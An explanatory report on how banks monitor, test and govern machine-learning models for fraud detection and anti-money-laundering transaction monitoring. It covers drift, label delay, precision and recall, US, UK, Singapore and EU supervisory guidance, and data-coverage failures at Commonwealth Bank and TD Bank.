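# Continuous monitoring and human review of AI in fraud detection and financial compliance

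## What these systems decide and how they fail after approval

Banks and payment firms have a legal duty to look for crime in the money they move, and software now does most of this work. It scores payments for fraud and compares names with sanctions lists. It also searches customers' transactions for signs of money laundering, the passing of criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until they look lawful. This search is called transaction monitoring. When the software flags a case, known as an alert, an investigator usually reads it and decides whether the bank should send the authorities a suspicious activity report, which records a suspicion, not proof of a crime. US filers sent 4.8 million of these reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal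 Year 2025* (2026).

Older monitoring systems consist of written rules. The Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, gives the example of a rule that raises an alert whenever a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. Such rules each cover one aspect of behaviour and produce many false alarms, so banks increasingly add machine-learning models, which learn from past cases what combinations of behaviour tend to precede a report. Before using a model, the bank validates it by critically assessing whether it is sound and performs as expected. But validation relies on past data. If customers and criminals later change their habits, or a supplier drops a field from the data, the model keeps producing scores that look normal.

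The example from here on is an invented bank. Each month, its monitoring model scores 1,000,000 transactions and alerts on 2,000, and investigators judge 300 of those suspicious. For simplicity, each alert covers one transaction, although real alerts often cover weeks of a customer's activity.

### One payment through the bank

Suppose a customer of this bank, the owner of a small import business, sends $9,000 to a foreign supplier she has never paid before. The payment system records the amount, the time, the two accounts, the country and the device she used. A data feed automatically copies the record to the detection systems. If the feed drops the record or leaves the country blank, the later checks run on incomplete data, possibly without an error message. The customer notices nothing, the authorities lose whatever the record would have revealed, and the bank carries a legal risk it does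 not know about. That risk can be large. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three institutions, including TD Bank.

The fraud score comes next, before the money leaves. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe this step from their experience at the travel site Booking.com. The system combines a model's score with rules written by investigators, then lets the request through, asks for additional verification, blocks it or passes it to an investigator. Most of this is automatic, in banks as well as in online retail. A false alarm means a refused payment for the customer, and lost income or wasted investigation time for the bank. Missing a fraud can be worse. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that one undetected fraudulent payment can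 cost a cardholder the entire credit balance or leave the merchant with a serious loss. Who pays depends partly on how soon the cardholder notices and on the bank's policy for reversing payments. The authorities then have to try to recover money that has already moved. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to FinCEN's recovery programme in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze about half.

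Sanctions screening also happens before the payment goes out. Software compares the names of the payer, the payee and the banks involved with lists of people and organisations that governments forbid firms to deal with. It has to allow for variant spellings, so it produces many near matches, which an employee clears by comparing birth dates or addresses. A false match delays a lawful payment, sometimes repeatedly for the same customer. A missed match means the bank makes a prohibited payment and the authorities lose the chance to freeze the money.

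Transaction monitoring, by contrast, takes place after the payment, so it cannot stop our importer's $9,000. The model compares the payment with her history. If she made two cash deposits of $9,500 in the preceding weeks, just below the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash, her score rises above the alert threshold the bank has chosen and the system raises an alert. Some banks instead use rules to raise alerts and a model to automatically close those it scores as unlikely to lead to a report. An investigator may then never see an alert that the model wrongly closes. A false alert mostly takes up staff time, though the customer may also have to answer questions about her business. If the system misses laundering, the laundering continues and the bank sees no loss to itself.

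The investigator now reads the importer's history and may ask her what the payment was for. The Dutch Banking Association stresses that Dutch analysts themselves decide whether to file a report. In the United States, a bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that transactions of $5,000 or more were, for instance, meant to evade reporting rules. FinCEN (2025) adds, in answers issued jointly with the banking regulators, that sums close to the $10,000 threshold do not by themselves require a report. The investigator therefore needs some reason beyond the two deposits to think that the importer split the cash on purpose.

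If the investigator wrongly closes the alert, the authorities receive no report and the customer's file shows that the alert was cleared. US rules do not require the bank to document why it did not file. If the investigator wrongly files, an innocent customer's name enters a database that 464 agencies can search, and the bank may restrict or close her account. She may not learn about the report, because the law keeps it secret. The National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* reports that US agencies clarified on 2 September 2026 that a bank may tell a customer that a restriction or closure relates to suspicious activity, provided that it does not reveal the report. Weak reports also take up the time of the police and prosecutors who have to search through them. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*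 quotes the US Treasury's Undersecretary Hurley complaining of filings "overwhelming the system with noise".

### Why fraud is easier to check than laundering

Fraud usually has a victim who wants the money back. In card fraud, the customer reports the unauthorised charge days or weeks later, and the bank learns that its system missed a case. These reports are incomplete because some victims never notice the charge, and a blocked payment produces no later complaint of fraud. Tax and colleagues therefore warn that automatic blocking hides the outcomes a firm needs to judge whether it blocked the right payments.

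Money launderers have no reason to complain to the bank, and the victims of the original crime cannot see the account. After a bank reports suspected laundering, it generally hears nothing more. According to *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project of AI Sweden with the banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, even when a reported case ends in a conviction, the bank rarely learns of it promptly, if at all. By the time it does, the criminals may have changed their methods.

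In the US, it seems very unlikely that more than a small fraction of suspicious activity reports lead to a verdict from which a bank could learn. The FBI counted 2,795 people convicted in fiscal 2025 who had some tie to reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, compared with 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. Dividing one number by the other would not give the true share, because other agencies also obtain convictions and a conviction may rest on reports from earlier years.

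Regulators also supervise the two kinds of model differently. American Banker's *When AI suspects money laundering, banks struggle to explain why* reported that regulators have seldom asked banks to explain their fraud detection models, which they have treated as a way for banks to reduce their own losses. Banks do have to justify their money laundering models to their supervisors, who expect detailed records, and errors in these models are harder to discover.

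### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a detection system works. Precision is the share of alerts that prove justified, and recall is the share of all bad cases that the system alerts on.

Precision = justified alerts ÷ all alerts

Recall = justified alerts ÷ (justified alerts + missed cases)

The invented bank's precision is 300/2,000, or 15%. Investigators review the other 85% of alerts and close them. The precision figure depends on their judgement, because an alert counts as "justified" if an investigator found the case suspicious, even though no court has confirmed it.

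A bank cannot calculate the model's recall from the alerts alone. It knows that 300 of the 2,000 alerts were suspicious, but nobody has investigated the 998,000 transactions on which the model did not alert. If one in 10,000 of those is bad, the model missed about 100 cases and its recall is 300/400, or 75%. If one in 1,000 is bad, it missed 998 and its recall is 23%. Precision is 15% in either case. To estimate recall, the bank has to investigate a sample of cases below the alert threshold, which is called below-the-line testing.

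Raising recall generally lowers precision. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold until it has 4,000 alerts a month, and investigators find 50 more suspicious cases. Recall goes up, but precision falls to 350/4,000, just under 9%, and the bank needs twice as many investigators. No threshold removes both kinds of error. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN acknowledges in a rule it proposed in April 2026 that a firm cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. A bank therefore has to decide how much suspicious activity it is prepared to miss, and then check whether it is missing more than that.

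### Labels, label delay and drift

A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "fraud" or "not suspicious". Banks use labels to train a model and later to test it, so a wrong label harms both training and testing. There is no agreed standard for labelling laundering cases. The Dutch Banking Association lists three labels in use: whether an analyst escalated the case internally, whether the bank filed a report, and whether it ended the customer relationship. A label from a later stage is not necessarily more accurate.

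Models that detect money laundering typically learn to predict filed reports rather than confirmed crime, as *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) notes in a study of insurers, so they also learn the habits of the people who file them. Östman and colleagues describe investigators who may flag a transaction out of caution after a long run of false alarms, and others who wrongly close a case. If our importer's investigator files a report just to be safe, the next version of the model will learn to treat customers like the importer as suspicious.

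Label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period. For card fraud it lasts days or weeks. For money laundering, a US bank generally has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and a court's verdict may come years later or never. If the invented bank's model deteriorates on 1 March and labels take 60 days, the bank will not have complete outcomes for March until the end of May. By then the faulty model will have raised about 6,000 alerts.

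Drift is the general term for changes that make a model's training data out of date. It is usually divided into three kinds, a division that goes back to a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits that paper with unifying the field's terms. In this literature, X stands for the model's inputs (amount, country, account history) and Y for the outcome (bad or not).

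Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). For example, the invented bank takes over a rival whose customers are mostly farmers, and large seasonal payments for seed and machinery become common. Each payment may be just as risky as a similar one was before, but the model has learned from very few such payments. The bank can observe this drift at once by comparing new inputs with old ones.

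Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so that the same transaction now carries a different risk. For example, criminals might stop opening new accounts and start renting old ones from students. A $600 transfer from a student's five-year-old account, once almost certainly harmless, may now be stolen money. If the inputs look the same as before, comparing them won't reveal the change. The bank has to wait for labels, so concept drift is the most troublesome kind of drift when labels are late or poor.

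Prior shift is a change in how common the bad cases are, P(Y). In the payment data that *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examines, the fraud rate falls from 4.32% to 3.13% over three successive periods and then climbs back to 3.75%. (These rates are high; in ordinary payment traffic, fraud is generally below 1%.) Such a shift can make a model look broken even though it detects crime as well as before. Suppose the invented bank has 400 bad cases a month and catches 300. If the number of bad cases halves and the model still catches three quarters of them, it finds 150 but still raises about 1,700 false alarms, so precision drops from 15% to 8%.

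The kinds often occur together, and a fall in precision alone does not reveal which of them caused it.

### What periodic testing looks for

Besides drift, problems can come from the data feed, the investigators and outside suppliers. The table pairs each failure with the test that addresses it most directly. The tests for changed inputs, criminal behaviour, thresholds, labels and customer groups follow the practices that the Dutch Banking Association describes.

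| Failure | Example at the invented bank | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The feed drops all payments from one branch | Compare the number and value of transactions in the payment system with those that reached the model; count empty fields |
| Changed inputs | Farmers' seasonal payments become common | Compare the distribution of inputs and scores with a reference period |
| Changed criminal behaviour | Launderers begin to rent students' accounts | Track investigation outcomes by type of crime; investigate a sample of cases without alerts |
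| Wrong thresholds | Many suspicious cases score just below the cut-off | Investigate samples just above and just below the cut-off |
| Biased labels | Investigators file on importers out of caution | Have experienced analysts decide a sample of past cases again, without seeing the first decision |
| Unequal treatment of customer groups | Foreign-born customers receive far more false alerts | Compare alert rates and false-alarm rates between groups |
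| Inattentive reviewers | An investigator closes alerts without reading them, or accepts the model's output unchecked (automation bias) | Place test cases with known answers, unannounced, among the real alerts |
| Unannounced changes by a vendor | A supplier updates the fraud model overnight | Run a fixed set of stored cases at regular intervals and compare the scores with the earlier ones |

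## Deciding what to test, how often and who does it

A large bank runs dozens of detection systems and cannot run all these tests on every one each month, so it writes a plan. The plan lists the systems, ranks them by the damage a failure would cause, sets measures and limits, names a tester, and states what the bank will do when a measure crosses its limit.

US banks usually base their testing plans on the regulators' guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the current version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, on 17 April 2026. Bankers call it SR 26-2, its Fed number, or OCC Bulletin 2026-13.

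### Listing and ranking the systems

The inventory comes first, because a system that isn't listed won't get tested. The invented bank lists its transaction monitoring model, a fraud model bought from a vendor, its sanctions-screening software and some older written rules. For each it records the owner, the purpose, the version in use and the data feeds. Several systems often depend on the same feed. If one feed starts leaving the country field blank, the fraud model and the monitoring model can both get worse on the same day. Such shared dependence is one reason the agencies advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model.

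To rank a model under SR 26-2, a bank considers its "materiality", which combines its exposure (how much of the business depends on its output) and its purpose. The agencies generally regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others. They also consider inherent risk, which rises with complexity, the number of assumptions and the weakness of the data. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than keep it on the list and monitor whether it becomes material.

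In financial crime, the number of accounts or amount of money a model monitors is a poor guide on its own to how much testing it needs. A model that monitors a few hundred charity accounts covers little money, but it may be the bank's only check on a route for terrorist finance. It also helps to consider how long a failure could go unnoticed outside the bank. Missed laundering produces no complaints, so the invented bank ranks its monitoring model highest.

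### Setting limits

A limit has to allow for chance variation. The invented bank expects investigators to judge 300 of its 2,000 monthly alerts suspicious, a precision of 15%. If the alerts were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be √(2,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 16 cases. Precision would then fall between 13.4% and 16.6% (two standard deviations) in about 95% of months when the system was working normally, and between 12.6% and 17.4% (three standard deviations) in about 99.7% of them.

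With limits at two standard deviations, the bank gets a false warning about one month in 20. If it tracks eight unrelated measures this way, it gets at least one false warning in about a third of all months (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%), and staff will soon learn to ignore them. So the bank sets a warning level at two standard deviations, where the model's owner must explain the result, and a firm limit at three, which starts a formal response. Real alerts are not independent, because one customer can set off several and one investigator may judge hundreds, so results vary more from month to month than the standard deviation formula suggests. The bank should compare its limits with its own past months before relying on them.

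Precision needs an upper limit too. Stout, a consultancy, points out that a very low false-alarm rate may mean the alert thresholds no longer match the risk the bank has decided to accept. If precision jumps to 25%, the model may have stopped alerting on borderline cases, some of which investigators used to report.

### Choosing the tester

The agencies want each model to receive "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. They no longer insist that these people work in a particular part of the organization, and say that validation quality depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure". Stout reads this as permission for validators to work closer to the developers, as long as the bank can show that validation is rigorous and manages the conflicts of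 interest.

Anti-money-laundering law is stricter about the test of the compliance programme as a whole. A bank must designate an officer to run that programme. The explanation to FinCEN's April proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), says that neither this officer nor anyone who reports directly to the officer would generally be independent enough to test it. An outside consultant who wrote the bank's procedures or trained its staff may also have a conflict of interest. A small bank without an audit department can use its own employees if they take no part in the function they test. It cannot count a regulator's examination as its independent test.

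At the invented bank, the data scientists who run the model report to the compliance officer. They can produce the monthly figures, but a model risk team outside compliance validates the model, and internal audit tests the programme. Audit's job under SR 26-2 is to judge whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, and it would not normally repeat the validation.

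### Agreeing the response in advance

Once a limit is breached, the model's owners have reasons to explain it away. They might say that March was an unusual month or that the new investigators are still learning. The bank can reduce this temptation by deciding beforehand who acts, how quickly and with what powers.

The bank first investigates whether the fault lies in the data, the investigators or the model. It can then make an adjustment, such as lowering the alert threshold for one group of customers. SR 26-2 lists overlays (manual corrections to a model's output), recalibration and redevelopment among the remedies. If the fault is serious, the bank can restrict the model's use, for instance by no longer letting it close alerts that no person has read.

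Suspending a faulty monitoring model is difficult because the bank still has to monitor transactions without it. The invented bank keeps its old rules ready for this purpose. If those rules raised 5,000 alerts a month, the bank would need two and a half times its usual investigation hours. Unless it has arranged for the extra staff beforehand, its managers will be reluctant to suspend a model they know to be faulty.

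### Testing by the calendar and testing after events

If a fault begins at a random time, the next test comes, on average, half a test interval later. Suppose a fault makes the invented bank's model miss 150 suspicious cases a month that it used to catch. On average, the bank would miss about 900 of these cases before the next test if it tested yearly, 225 if it tested quarterly and 75 if it tested monthly. Label delay increases all three figures.

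More frequent testing has diminishing returns, however, because small samples are noisy. The bank has only about 460 alerts a week, so the standard deviation of weekly precision is 1.7 percentage points, twice the monthly figure. A firm limit set three standard deviations below the norm would let precision fall to 10% before it triggered a response. Weekly or daily checks suit measures that do not depend on investigators, such as the number of transactions that reach the model.

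The other approach is to test when something changes. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, a 2021 statement by the US agencies on anti-money-laundering models tied the frequency of validation to a bank's risk profile and to changes in it, such as new products, customer types or locations, and mergers. FinCEN now proposes something similar for risk assessments, the documents in which a bank sets out where it is exposed to crime. There would be no fixed timetable, but a bank would have to update them promptly after any change that it knows, or has reason to know, significantly alters its risk. Many banks had objected to an earlier draft because they thought it implied a single annual assessment, whereas they assess risks all year.

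Event-triggered tests find faults quickly when the bank knows about the event. For example, the bank can run a test the same evening a vendor publishes a release note. But some vendors change their software without telling customers, and the bank gets no notice when launderers adopt a new method, such as renting students' accounts. The bank therefore also needs to run tests on a regular schedule.

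The agencies accept that a bank may sometimes urgently need to use a model before validation is finished. In that case, they advise the bank to tell users about the model's limitations and to restrict the model or monitor it more closely.

### A plan for the invented bank's model

The figures below are illustrative. A real bank would derive them from its own history and risks.

| Item | Plan for the transaction monitoring model |
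|---|---|
| Purpose | Raise money-laundering alerts on 1,000,000 transactions a month |
| Rank | Highest: the law requires monitoring, and missed cases produce no complaints |
| Owner | Head of monitoring, who reports to the compliance officer |
| Every day | Compare transactions in the payment system with those that reached the model. Limit: 0.1% missing |
| Every month | Count alerts. Warning outside 1,800–2,200; limit outside 1,700–2,300 |
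| Every month, once investigators have decided the cases | Calculate precision. Warning outside 13.4–16.6%; limit outside 12.6–17.4% |
| Every quarter | Investigate a sample of transactions without alerts; have senior staff decide 100 closed alerts again; compare false-alarm rates between customer groups |
| Every year | The model risk team validates the model; internal audit tests the programme |
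| After an event | Repeat the relevant tests after a new product, a merger, a change to a data feed, a software update, an official warning about a new criminal method or a breached limit |
| Response to a warning | The owner explains it in writing within 10 working days |
| Response to a breached limit | The model risk team investigates within 5 working days and may order an adjustment or restriction |
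| Suspension | The chief risk officer decides within 2 working days of the team's request; the old rules and a reserve of investigators take over |

Suppose investigators judge only 240 of March's 2,000 alerts suspicious. Precision is 12%, which breaches the limit. The model risk team first checks the data feed and finds nothing missing. Senior staff then review 100 of the 1,760 closed alerts without seeing the original decisions, and judge three suspicious. If that rate holds for all the closed alerts, investigators wrongly closed about 53. Adding those to the 240 gives 293, or a precision of 14.7%, which is normal. So the model may be working as before, and the bank may have a problem with its investigators.

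Three errors in a sample of 100 closed alerts are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to over 8%, so the team has to review more closed alerts before it decides. If it had retrained the model immediately, the new version would have learned from the wrongly closed cases.

### What the April 2026 guidance contains

The agencies divide validation into three activities. One of them, an assessment of conceptual soundness, examines the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that developers ran. If a model is too complex for anyone to check its theory directly, the agencies suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing it with other models. A validator of the invented bank's model should ask whether past reports are a sensible target for the model to predict, since some investigators file reports out of caution.

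In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's output with what actually happened. Banks rarely learn whether suspected money laundering was real, so for laundering models they have to use their investigators' opinions as the comparison instead. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected after changes in products, customers, data or markets. The agencies don't set a frequency for this work, which depends on factors such as the model's purpose, its materiality and the arrival of new data.

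Banks that buy a model may not receive its code, its training data or a full explanation of how it works. The agencies still expect them to understand the design as far as they can, monitor the results and justify any customisation. A bank can do much of this without the missing information, because it controls the model's inputs and sees its outputs.

The agencies have narrowed their definition of a model. A tool now counts only if it is complex and quantitative and uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into estimates. Simple arithmetic and deterministic rules without such theory are excluded, so a rule that flags every cash deposit above $10,000 is not a model. Stout thinks basic alert thresholds in general may no longer count either, and advises banks to document how they reclassify each system. But a bank may have used statistics to choose a threshold, which could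 bring the rule back within the definition.

The scope still includes ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to set controls for them through their general risk management. In November, the OCC (2026) added a separate, non-binding framework on these systems for examiners of national banks.

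The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management.

### What it replaced

SR 26-2 replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that the FDIC adopted in 2017. In the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

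According to the law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old guidance was meant mainly for institutions with at least $1 billion in assets and was far more detailed. It covered early-warning measures, checks on computer code, validators' reporting lines and pay, and the analysis of overrides, cases where staff overrule a model. Early warnings and overrides are important in fraud and money-laundering work, where confirmed outcomes arrive late and people review much of the output. Banks can still track them, but a compliance team that wants a budget for this can no longer cite a specific passage in the guidance.

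The agencies also withdrew the 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models, and Orrick notes that they put nothing specific in its place. The statement had not imposed a particular framework, but it had assured banks that they need not run duplicate tests to satisfy both model validation and anti-money-laundering rules. The OCC's *Bulletin 2021-19* (2021) also recognised the benefits of updating these models quickly as threats evolve.

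### Duties that bind

The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme that includes "an independent audit function to test programs". Congress kept this wording when it overhauled the act in 2021. The duty applies to the programme as a whole and does not require the bank to validate each model. But the law also requires monitoring to be reasonably designed. Mondaq's *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, a commentary on the 2021 statement, warned that a regulator could easily find that an automated monitoring system fails this standard if the bank has not reviewed, tested and validated it. The statement has been withdrawn, but this argument does not depend on it.

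On 3 August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the act involving its programme and its reporting of suspicious activity, according to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026). The firm must also re-examine past transactions and submit to an independent review of its programme.

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would keep independent testing for every type of institution the programme rules cover. Testers would have to use objective criteria and judge whether the programme is effective, without substituting their own preferences for the bank's reasonable decisions. The larger change is in enforcement, where banking regulators could take certain actions over how a bank runs a properly established programme only for the most serious deficiencies, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The comment period closed on 9 June 2026. The Fed published a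 matching proposal in July, and in late October Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the agencies' programme rules as proposals. The existing rules apply until the new ones become final.

New York goes further for the institutions that its Department of Financial Services regulates. Under Part 504, a 2016 regulation, they must test their transaction monitoring and sanctions filtering systems from end to end, before and after putting them into use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016). They must also keep analysing whether the controls remain relevant and, according to the analytics firm Crisil, record every change to a rule or threshold. Since 2018, the board or a senior officer has had to certify compliance by 15 April each year,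 Crowe's *AML Compliance and NYDFS Part 504 Certification* reports. Part 504 applies to the whole monitoring programme, so the simple rules that SR 26-2 leaves out still need testing. A bank can choose how often to run most tests, but the person who certifies compliance will want recent results.

### For and against the looser approach

Supporters of SR 26-2 argue that the old guidance had become a checklist. Orrick cites complaints from the industry and comments by the OCC that examiners and banks applied it more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that it did not require those banks to validate their models every year. Rigid rules can also make detection worse. If every change to a model needs months of paperwork, a bank may keep using one that it knows is out of date. Validating trivial spreadsheets also leaves validators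 less time for the monitoring model.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework suited large language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labelled guidance. The article expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests its AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that banks must still face the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more confident that examiners already have tools to ensure these systems operate safely.

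It is less certain that examiners will use those tools. The OCC and FDIC have also finalised new standards for unsafe or unsound practices and for formal supervisory criticisms (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder to issue, because they could obstruct the oversight of AI-related risks.

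None of these writers measures how many model failures the old guidance prevented or the cost of preventing each one, so the dispute rests largely on judgement. The risk seems greater for models whose errors stay hidden. A bank that neglects its monitoring model saves money and may not learn of missed transactions until a regulator or prosecutor reconstructs several years of them. Independent testing under the Bank Secrecy Act is the main protection against this, so FinCEN's proposed limits on enforcement matter at least as much as the wording of SR 26-2.

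### The UK, Singapore and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority took a firmer approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. The statement covers banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks should sort their models into tiers, have each one independently validated and revalidate it at intervals based on its tier. The regulator also asks them to consider applying these controls to important, complex rules that do not count as models, which is close to the opposite of the US exclusion.

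The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and, unlike SR 26-2, cover generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI and rank each use by impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties mostly do not apply to these systems. The act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but expressly excepts AI used to detect financial fraud. Its list of high-risk uses does not mention banks' transaction monitoring. A bank that reused its fraud score to decide who gets a loan would probably lose the exception and have to meet the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses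 such as credit scoring.

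## Checking that every transaction and list reaches the system

The invented bank's plan begins with a daily count of the transactions that reached the model. This count comes before any statistics because the bank calculates precision, estimated recall and measures of drift from those transactions, so all of these figures can look normal even if a payment never arrives.

### Reconciling counts and values

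Suppose the bank launches instant payments in June. Its developers give these payments a new transaction code, but nobody adds the code to the list that the data feed uses to select records for the monitoring model. The feed skips the payments without an error message. At the end of the month, an analyst compares the payment systems' records with the model's log.

| Payment type | Count in payment systems | Count received by model | Value in payment systems | Value received by model |
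|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 620,000 | 620,000 | $31m | $31m |
| Ordinary transfers | 300,000 | 300,000 | $240m | $240m |
| Cash | 50,000 | 50,000 | $20m | $20m |
| International wires | 30,000 | 30,000 | $210m | $210m |
| Instant payments | 50,000 | 0 | $45m | $0 |
| Total | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 | $546m | $501m |

Investigators still find the usual 300 suspicious cases among the model's 2,000 alerts, so precision does not change. A drift test also detects no change, because the mix of payments reaching the model is the same as before. Suppose the model misses 100 bad cases among the transactions it scores, and there are another 100 among the instant payments, which never reach it. The bank's true recall is 300/500, or 60%. But if the bank estimates missed cases by sampling the transactions that the model scored, it will estimate recall at about 75%, because the sample excludes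 instant payments.

The reconciliation shows that 4.8% of transactions and 8.2% of their value are missing. A daily reconciliation would have shown a breach of the bank's 0.1% limit almost as soon as customers began to use the new service. The analyst should take the first set of figures from the systems that move the money, because a data warehouse further along the chain may already have lost the records.

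Comparing values catches some errors that comparing counts does not. If a feed drops the decimal point, a payment of $90.00 arrives as $9,000 and the count stays the same. Totals can also agree by accident, for instance when a feed loses 500 payments and sends 500 others twice. A thorough reconciliation therefore matches each payment by its unique reference number. Some mismatches are harmless. A payment made just before midnight may not reach the model until the next day, so the bank can carry it over and investigate only if it is still missing then.

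The limit on missing transactions should apply to each payment type separately. A limit of 0.1% on the total would allow about 1,000 transactions a month to go missing, which could be every payment from the bank's charity accounts.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia missed most of the reports due from one channel in this way for almost three years. In May 2012, it introduced deposit machines that counted cash and credited it to an account immediately. The bank had to report any cash deposit of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, within 10 business days, and an automatic process found these deposits by searching for two transaction codes. The bank tested the process at launch and it worked. That November, the bank introduced a third code for some of the deposits to fix an error message on its banking website, but nobody added the code to the search. The bank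 therefore reported 53,506 deposits late, worth A$624.7 million, according to the facts it agreed with AUSTRAC and published with *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

The fault came to light in August 2015, after AUSTRAC could not find cash reports for two large deposits that the bank had mentioned in a suspicion report. The late reports made up only 2.3% of the cash reports the bank filed over the period, so a bank-wide total might not have looked odd. But they covered about 95% of the reportable deposits at the machines. A monthly comparison of large deposits with reports filed for each channel would have exposed the fault within weeks. The bank agreed to pay A$700 million for this and other breaches.

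### Following a field from end to end

A payment can also arrive with details missing or wrong. To check for this, a tester picks a few payments and traces every field from the original record, through each file and conversion, to the value the model uses. For the importer's $9,000 payment, the tester would check that the country is still her supplier's, not that of a bank along the route, that the amount is in the right currency, and that the account history joined to the payment is hers.

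This takes time, so a bank can do it only for a small sample and after changes to a feed. The bank can automatically count empty fields across all records every day, but that won't reveal a field filled with the wrong value.

A count of empty fields would have caught a second fault at Commonwealth Bank. In October 2012, an error in merging data from two systems left the account type blank for 778,370 accounts. Many monitoring rules depended on whether an account was personal or commercial, so they did not work as intended on these accounts. The bank discovered the coding error in June 2014 and corrected it by September, but took until October 2015 to fill in the blank fields. Nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored in those three years.

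### Covering every product and payment type

Reconciliation can still fail if the analyst's list of payment types is incomplete. A coverage test therefore starts from the ledger. The tester extracts every transaction code used in the past year and identifies the rule or model that monitors each one. Some codes, such as those for the bank's own interest postings, may need no monitoring, but someone with the authority to exclude them should record why. The bank should repeat the test before launching a product, and again with live data soon afterwards.

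TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, left most of its transactions out of its monitoring system. The system lacked the codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries wages and bill payments, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). It also missed nearly all cheques and similar instruments. According to the US Department of Justice, 92% of transactions by number, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. The share by value was 74%, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*.

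FinCEN found that the gaps lasted well over a decade. TD Bank regularly assessed its coverage, and a 2017 assessment correctly reported that nobody was monitoring domestic ACH payments. Later assessments recorded ACH as covered because the system monitored a small number of international ACH payments. The bank never mapped or tested which transactions the system covered. In the summer of 2023, as the bank prepared to replace the system, a consultant warned that the new one would raise far more alerts, partly because it would include transactions that the old one left out.

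A coverage test would have exposed the gap in the first year, but probably would not have closed it on its own. Staff at TD Bank proposed a rule for domestic ACH payments in 2012, and a senior manager rejected it. The Justice Department called the exclusion intentional. Even after August 2023, executives attended at least four presentations on the difference between the two systems without telling regulators, and the bank began to reduce the risk only after one of its regulators learned of the gaps. The results of a coverage test therefore need to reach people outside the team that would have to pay for the extra alerts, such as internal audit and the board. The bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering in October 2024 and agreed to pay US authorities a total of about $3.09 billion, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024).

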